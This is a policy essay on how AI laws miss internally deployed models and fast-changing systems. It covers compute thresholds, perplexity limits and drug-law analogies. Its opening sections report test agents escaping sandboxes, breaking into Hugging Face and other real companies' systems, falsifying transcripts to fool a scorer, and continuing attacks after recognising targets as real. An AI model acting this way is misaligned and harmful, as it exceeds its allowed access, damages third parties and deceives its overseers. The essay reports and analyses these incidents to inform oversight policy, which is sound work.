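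The agents worked in isolated environments with no internet access, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, which did have access. In May, during training, agents that could not get the files they needed began leaving notes for one another there. By 26 May they had found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. After a security alert on 27 June, other staff traced unusual activity to the test and the improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

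The next day, agents started a new message board by creating folders whose names were messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents used it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but continued.

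Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack became public more slowly:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
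| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 | OpenAI connects them to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could tell from the log that an autonomous AI system was responsible for the intrusion, but it suspected that someone had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open-weight one. KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face later found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. A regulator who relied on reports from victims would have known that there had been an attack, but not which company to inspect.

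A rule triggered by public release would not have applied to the research model. It could have covered the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use, but the version in the test had fewer safeguards. OpenAI believes that the protections on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. If so, a regulator who examined only the public version would have seen a safer system than the one in the test.

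California's law also covers internal use and had been in force since 1 January. But Jonathan Snow, an official in the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of reportable incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. This comes close to the fourth kind, but the changes were small and the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer.

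Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI now wants the law changed too, and has asked California to require developers to monitor models for attacks on other organisations' confidential information during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

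Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI's records. For METR's investigation, two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. The investigation was independent in that OpenAI did not pay for it, but OpenAI set the scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether treating OpenAI harshly would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its findings and says the report notes every case where OpenAI removed something important to them.

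### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

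In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually identified the system as real but did not stop. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

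Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they could not have alerted a regulator. Anthropic might not have discovered the incidents either without the review.

A release rule would not have covered the research model in this case either. It may also not have covered Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic doesn't say whether these runs took place before or after it released the models. The rule would have applied only if they were already released, and even then the test versions lacked the public versions' filters and monitoring, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks.

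Some release rules could even have made incidents like these more likely. A company that must test a model for dangerous cyber skills before launch has to run the kind of exercise in which these attacks happened. That is a reason to regulate how companies contain their tests, and such a rule would have to apply before release.

Anthropic regards its incidents mainly as operational failures, while OpenAI's agents had to find new security flaws to get out. This difference matters for judging the models, but much less for the victims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. The true number is probably higher, since many such cases would be discovered only if the company looked for them.

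### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined the laws and bills of 2025 and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. One gap is that it is often unclear whether a law applies at all. The EU's AI Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, because staff usually need to connect a model to tools before they can use it. Nobody has yet tested this interpretation. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not cover AI that speeds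 up commercial development.

California and New York require companies to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the organisation, but neither state defines the word. The definition matters for cases like OpenAI's research model. Few employees used it, which suggests limited use, but the July test launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. New York borrowed much of California's wording, so California's interpretation may matter elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes the same argument about how California puts its law into practice.

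The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request, even for internal models. But enforcement would begin only when a model is released, so a company that didn't release its model could refuse.

Another gap is that a company can assess an internal model once and then keep changing it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that passes an assessment in January and gets further training and new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change seemed worth reporting. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the AI Act calls for a new assessment when a change, such as new tools or more computing time, materially undermines the old one. The developer decides whether that has happened, as developers also do in California and New York.

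The remaining gap is that regulators can't check what companies tell them. California and New York ask for summaries of risk assessments and not for the underlying test results. In Europe, detailed reports on a model fall due only when the company places it on the market. Before that, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. This table sets out the duties that matter most for internal models:

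| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How regulators learn who is covered** | No registration | Developers register every two years | Developers notify the Commission about models above the compute threshold |
| **Regular reports on internal use** | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Confidential risk summaries every three months | A general safety framework, with detailed reports once a model is on the market |
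| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect only in January 2027, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European code comes closest to covering the July attack, because it calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. But it would apply only if the research model fell within the EU's AI Act.

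A developer can replace California's schedule with "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the state's emergency office in writing, according to the clause reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California Legislature also exempted the summaries from public-records requests, so outside experts cannot check them for mistakes. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an anonymised annual account of critical safety incidents, but it need not include attacks below the threshold.

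Employees could fill some of this gap. California protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer who happened to notice the message board might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

Fines in California can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025), but the state can punish only the violations it finds out about. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this allegation, correct or not, because the models were public and the documents were supposed to be. Outsiders could not make a similar complaint about a missing confidential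 report on a model they didn't know existed.

### What companies could report instead

The laws let companies decide most of what goes into these reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The proposal covers public models if the developer also uses them for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, so a company couldn't leave a model out of its reports just because customers can use it too.

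They would start with four questions. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some? How do the abilities of its internal and public models differ? What safeguards are in place? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? The answers would help a regulator reach its own conclusions about risk, whereas the state laws mainly require companies to report theirs.

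The first question addresses the central failure at OpenAI, where staff saw the message board but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp its significance. But a report might still have come too late. Charnock and colleagues propose one every 90 days, or sooner if there is a significant change. The agents left their first note on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face 60 days later, so both could have happened between two reports. An earlier report would have required OpenAI to recognise the change as significant, which it failed to do. Incident reports with a lower threshold, covering escapes from a test environment even when nobody is hurt, would have had a better chance of warning the regulator in time.

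One objection to any of this is that it would expose trade secrets. Disclosing the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy and might push rivals to speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues propose giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators and publishing a general summary. METR's investigation used a similar arrangement. The investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. Confidential reporting can therefore address much of the objection, although a company still has to trust the regulator not to leak.

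Disclosure can also create security risks, because a description of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or a model get around the monitoring. The agents in the July attack had read the public research paper and code for ExploitGym, and used them to plan ways of deceiving the scorer. This risk is a good reason to keep the details of safeguards out of public reports, but not to withhold them from a regulator who can store them securely.

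Companies might also look less carefully for problems if they had to report everything they found. Anthropic reviewed its tests voluntarily, and might have hesitated to do so if each discovery could have led to a fine. A law could reduce this risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

Finally, a regulator might receive more than it could read. Quarterly summaries from a few large developers should be manageable. The raw evidence would be much harder to review, since only about one in 23,500 of the test runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues mention a proposal to make reports longer or shorter depending on how much the risk has changed,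 so a company could confirm its previous report if little had happened. That would save time, but the regulator would still need to check some of the claims.

Charnock and colleagues believe companies have little incentive to mislead, because their written statements could later be used against them. That deterrent works only if somebody can eventually discover the truth. They also suggest outside access, which is a better idea. They report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, so inspection is practical, at least when companies agree to it.

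### When tests do not show what a model will do

Even an inspector with full access may not be able to predict a model's behaviour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests work in other industries because a causal theory connects the test to later use. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds, when it decelerates less sharply. Drug trials likewise rely on theories of how traits such as body weight affect a patient's response.

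A deep learning model has no comparable theory. It learns whatever patterns in its training data help it produce the right output, and these are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy to check that it refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happens to contain "help", the toy could pass by refusing any sentence with that word. It might then tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked without using it. Proving safety mathematically is also infeasible, because even proving that a large language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter is computationally intractable.

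Regulators approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because a trial on a representative sample of patients is good evidence about similar patients. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that does one narrow job for a predictable group of users, but it is much weaker for a general-purpose model, which people constantly put to new uses and some deliberately try to break.

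The argument also applies mainly to tests in which a model shows no dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a server during a test, the regulator knows it can do so, but if it doesn't, the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or no help. METR found that the agents in July reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so testing one agent in isolation would have underestimated what they could do. Tests can therefore justify a restriction more easily than they can show that a system is safe.

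Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise tests more often, which makes a pass even harder to interpret. In the 2026 incidents, models reasoned about whether they were in a test and how it worked. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then wrongly persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. None of this shows a model hiding its abilities from testers. But if a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks the situation is real, a good test result is weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

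Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for every high-risk AI decision. This makes sense for a bail hearing or a medical diagnosis, where a person can consider each case. It is much harder when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once. Even when people at OpenAI looked into the warning in June, they let the test continue.

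## Why do legal definitions miss AI systems that change quickly?

Even a regulator who could find and test every AI system would need a law that defines which ones it covers. Legislators can take years to agree on the wording, while developers keep working. SB 1047, the broader bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models above that line to be especially dangerous. Supporters chose the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

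In September 2024, the same month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding, and a far smaller version called o1-mini also beat many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that people disagree about whether the bill would have covered o1, and that it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

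### Five changes that a definition can miss

A system can become more dangerous in at least five ways while its legal description stays the same.

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, an outside developer who further trains a model built with 3 × 10^25 operations can use almost 10^25 more without becoming the provider of a new model. That is about as much as it takes to train a whole model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most modifiers need far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that many people in the industry expect future gains to come from reinforcement learning methods that use much less compute than pre-training.

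In distillation, a new model is trained on a larger model's answers and can acquire some of its skills in a short, cheap training run. The compute used in that run therefore doesn't show how capable the new model is. A regulator could also count the compute that produced the larger model's answers, but would first have to know where the answers came from.

Adding tools doesn't change the training figure either. Someone can connect a model to a web browser, a program that runs code, or other models without changing its parameters. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this surrounding software "scaffolding" and argue that the risks of a modern system come increasingly from it.

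A user can also give the model more computing time per answer. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. The longer reasoning will often produce a better answer, but the model's training compute stays the same. How dangerous the model is therefore depends partly on how much its user can spend on computing.

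Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards. The modified model retains roughly the same knowledge but complies with requests that the original refused. If a regulator tested only the original release, its refusals could have hidden some of what the modified version can do.

The developer controls only some of these changes. It decides whether to train the model further, and it can limit the tools and computing time available to customers who use its servers. But it can't control what other people do with a downloaded copy, so a duty to report changes won't cover theirs unless the law also applies to people who modify the model.

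### What happens to a threshold of 10^25

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, through better designs, data and training methods. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^25 operations because training a model with a worrying capability takes that much compute. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the same capability will take about 1.1 × 10^24 operations two years later. If it falls sixfold each year, the capability will take about 2.8 × 10^23, a thirty-sixth of the original amount. In either case, a developer could build a model with that capability and the rule would not apply.

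Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. After two years, a level of performance that first took 10^25 operations would need about 3 × 10^24 at the slowest rate and about 3.6 × 10^23 at the fastest, a difference of more than eightfold. The estimate is based on how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out later gains from reasoning.

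*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, cites figures from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI employee. He put the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 and the cost of training an equivalent model today at about $73. That is an average fall of about 2.5-fold a year over the roughly seven years since OpenAI announced GPT-2. The essay describes this as a gain in training efficiency, but cheaper computing accounts for some of it, so the number of operations needed probably fell by less. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and savings at that scale may not carry over to frontier models.

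A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper, because more companies can afford 10^25 operations and the rule starts to cover models well behind the frontier. This was the most common criticism of SB 1047's trigger, and its drafters responded by adding a requirement that the training compute had cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a broad rule would distract a regulator with few technical staff from the systems that matter most.

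Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can also depend on whether the regulator counts post-training. When governments first proposed these thresholds, pre-training took roughly 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. If a model uses 9 × 10^24 operations in pre-training and post-training takes 15 per cent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^25. That model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 only if the regulator counts post-training.

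Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases where a compute threshold is harder to apply. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't obvious whether the wasted compute counts toward the threshold. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, which also takes compute. A future model might keep learning while people use it, so its training would never end. A company might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below it.

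A legislature could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and one state would then regulate a model that another did not. Companies would also have a reason to choose the accounting that kept them just under the threshold. To catch them, a regulator would have to audit training records in detail, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would make anyone safer.

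The compute threshold is still the best trigger for identifying very large training runs before they start. In mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed the existing thresholds. That makes compute a reasonable basis for a duty to notify the government, where a mistake leads to some paperwork. It is a much weaker basis for a ban, which would stop harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

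### Five targets for a rule

A rule could target any of five things: the compute used to train a model, the abilities the model shows in tests, how people use it, the company that develops it, or the outcome legislators fear.

| Target | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Very large training runs, before they start | Small, efficient or distilled models, and later changes | Stay just under the line, or rely on longer reasoning |
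| **Measured capability** | Dangerous skills in a model of any size | Skills that testers fail to bring out, or that appear later | Submit a weaker variant, then add tools |
| **Use** | Harmful applications of any model, old or new | Theft, internal work and accidents during testing | Sell general access and leave risky applications to customers |
| **Developer** | All the work of a large company, including unreleased models | Small companies, outside modifiers and foreign laboratories | Divide the work among separate companies |
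| **Outcome** | Superintelligence built by any method | Dangerous systems that fall short of it | Dispute that the system qualifies, and avoid tests that might prove it |

A legal trigger based on measured capability comes closest to what regulators care about, and the compulsory reviews in the Gottheimer bill would use one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a trigger could eventually work for clearly dangerous traits, such as a persistent tendency to deceive people in harmful ways. But researchers don't yet agree on how to measure these traits, or on whether deception in an experiment predicts deception in ordinary use. The traits are also likely to emerge during training, when a model is hardest to assess.

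People who worry about innovation tend to prefer rules on how AI is used, because these leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can burden developers just as heavily, because the businesses that adopt AI bear the compliance costs first, and fewer of them will buy it if those costs are high. Their examples are the EU's AI Act and several state bills that followed it.

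Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that build frontier systems. The rules would cover any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a certain amount. American law treats banks and insurers in a similar way, because their risky products change too quickly for a legislature to list. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, so a regulator could get to know each one. It could then ask about matters that have little to do with any particular model, such as how the company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

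This trigger would have covered both research models in the July 2026 incidents, however much compute they took and whether or not anyone planned to release them. It would also cover distilled models and small ones like o1-mini if a large company made them. The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be, so a legislature could use the same trigger for light reporting duties or for licences.

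California's law already tests company size, but by revenue rather than spending. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell could fall below the $500 million threshold. Spending is a better measure, although legislators would have to count the spending of related companies together to stop a developer from avoiding the test by dividing its work among them. They would also need to exclude large companies that spend heavily on much narrower AI, such as self-driving cars.

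The main weakness of a spending trigger is that a dangerous system need not come from a large company. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model may spend only a few hundred dollars. And if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, small companies will eventually be able to build what only large ones can build now. A spending trigger would still cover the leading developers, but it would gradually miss more of the capabilities that are dangerous regardless of who has them.

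### The definitions in the superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines several of these targets: training compute for its pause, an outcome for its permanent ban on superintelligence, and a list of abilities for its ban on "precursor" systems.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in at least two ways. Their one-page summary covers a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers one that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A model that equals people at programming, translation and exam questions arguably meets the first description already. The second is much narrower, but a court would need a list of domains to decide what "most" means,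 and no agreed list exists. Both versions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity.

A lawyer would object that if a ban is defined by outcome, nobody can apply it in time. A prosecutor who wanted to stop a training run would have to prove that a system which did not yet exist would be able to disempower humanity, and the company's experts would deny it. If she waited for better evidence, she might not get it until the disaster happened. Companies would also look for designs that were arguably legal, as they do with tax law, and some would treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Unlike a tax, which still raises money when people partly avoid it, a ban on superintelligence fails if a single company gets around it.

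Nuclear agreements suggest a different approach. They set limits that an inspector can check without predicting a war, rather than banning weapons capable of ending civilisation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, prohibits any nuclear test explosion, however small. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, and exporters apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The equivalent for AI would be to ban specific abilities that come before superintelligence, such as a system's ability to copy itself to new computers without help or to acquire money and computing power on a large scale.

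According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the Sanders bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. The ban explicitly includes internal deployment, so it avoids the gap in laws that apply only once a system is released.

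The first item on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories already have. It has good evidence from the sponsors, who said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, published in November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the definition does not qualify "automate".

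A court might read the clause more narrowly and apply it only to a system that could run the whole research process. Supporters of a pause might be happy for it to cover current systems. But a developer needs to know in advance which reading is right, because the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The existing bill uses that term once without defining it, so a shorter bill would need to add a definition.

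The one-page summary covers a system that someone "can easily" modify to reach the prohibited level, which would include an open-weight model whose safeguards a stranger could remove in an afternoon. The original developer could then be liable for changes other people might make, and would have to guess how easy those changes were. The bill's pause on fine-tuning would also cover small changes that the EU's one-third rule would not, but only if the original model was above the compute threshold.

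The bill provides for adjusting that threshold every year. If training efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^25 would be out of date by a factor of three just before each adjustment, compared with a factor of nine after two years without an adjustment. But the regulator would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. The threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient if a certain capability is dangerous no matter who has it, but rise as leading developers use more compute if the aim is to regulate only the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no adjustment will help much if training compute becomes a poor guide to what a model can do.

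ControlAI also distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, but it would ban only superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour define precursors as the tools, techniques and resources that are critical to building superintelligence, including computing power and current AI systems. They want international agreements to regulate and monitor precursors rather than ban them, because many have valuable uses, such as AlphaFold, an AI system that has led to breakthroughs in biology. They also expect a ban on one precursor to push developers towards another. For example, if the United States banned new data centres, companies could spend the money on better algorithms and use the data centres they already have.

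This would preserve more of AI's benefits than banning every system with a precursor trait. But Leahy and Alfour again describe superintelligence by an outcome, as systems powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete" humanity. Their proposal would therefore depend on monitoring precursors to tell when a project was getting close, and governments would still have to agree on measurable limits for that.

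Measurable limits can also fail if they track the wrong thing. The 1994 US assault weapons ban covered many semi-automatic rifles by listing features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed those features and sold rifles that fired in much the same way. A list of AI precursors would have the same weakness if developers could remove the listed traits from a system without making it less dangerous.

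### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers compare their models by how well they predict text, which is what pre-training teaches a model to do. He argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He also wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. One condition for crossing them might be a replacement for the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

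Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Suppose a model predicts four tokens of code in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the model's log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

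OpenAI tests its models on code from its own internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). These are the scores that Pachocki published, converted to perplexity on the assumption that he used natural logarithms:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
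| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | New capabilities that nobody can yet name |

The descriptions come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, which also reports Pachocki's warning that an avalanche of pre-training advances could begin as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which score. A limit on perplexity would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and could not be set exactly where a known danger begins.

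Perplexity has an advantage over training compute. If researchers find a more efficient way to pre-train a model, they need less compute to reach a given score, but the score means much the same as before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, preferred perplexity for this reason. A developer can also track the score during training, so it could stop a run before crossing the limit.

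Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, concedes four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers train and test their models on different data, which makes scores hard to compare between companies. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out advances after pre-training, particularly step-by-step reasoning, which makes models much more capable without improving their scores. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so changing a limit by equal steps would allow unequal gains in capability.

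Of these omissions, leaving out reasoning does the most damage to a legal limit. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, because that progress came from post-training and reasoning. Some of the similarity may also come from a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

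In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He compared the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued at a fixed perplexity (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent).

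If the result holds elsewhere, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed frontier models, especially if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into post-training. That shift would probably make the remaining progress faster than he estimates. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile, because it would give safety researchers more time.

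Companies could also manipulate their scores. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives that letter a probability of zero, it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. Subtler versions would be harder to spot. An outside inspector would need access to each company's base model to check a score, and The Vanguard USA reported no other developer agreeing to the proposal. Perplexity would be useful as one of several measures developers report, but a law that relied on it alone would repeat the main mistake of compute thresholds, because it would not cover anything that happens after pre-training.

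### How drug law met the same problem

Drug legislators have faced fast-changing products for decades. For most of that time, governments banned compounds one by one, and chemists responded by slightly changing the molecule to make a new drug, or analogue, that was not yet banned. Congress tried to solve this with a 1986 law that treated a substance as illegal if its structure and effects were "substantially similar" to those of a banned drug. Prosecutors then had to prove the similarity, and expert witnesses often disagreed about it.

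Banning variants of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, one at a time was slow. The Drug Enforcement Administration banned acetyl fentanyl in 2015 and furanyl fentanyl in 2016, and sellers moved on to others. In February 2018 the agency temporarily banned the whole class, which it defined by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025.

The American class-wide ban achieved its narrow aim, as new fentanyl analogues largely disappeared, but it did not make drug users safer overall. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2021 that law enforcement had encountered fentanyl-related substances about 7,000 times in 2016 and 2017, but fewer than 800 times in the next two years. China's own class-wide ban in May 2019 may have contributed to the fall. Ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, remained widely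 available, and American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Some sellers also turned to nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the American ban did not cover.

Britain chose an even broader definition. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which took effect on 26 May 2016, bans the supply of almost any substance that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. The Home Office's 2018 review found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs. The share of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had used them in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent. But much of the trade moved to street dealers, and use continued among homeless people and prisoners. Deaths involving these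 drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018.

Britain's definition by effect also left it unclear whether some substances were banned. Before the Act took effect, the government accepted its scientific advisers' view that the ban did not cover the inhalants known as poppers, because they did not act directly on the brain. A court later cast doubt on this reasoning. An AI law that banned systems by their effects could lead to similar disputes about much less familiar science.

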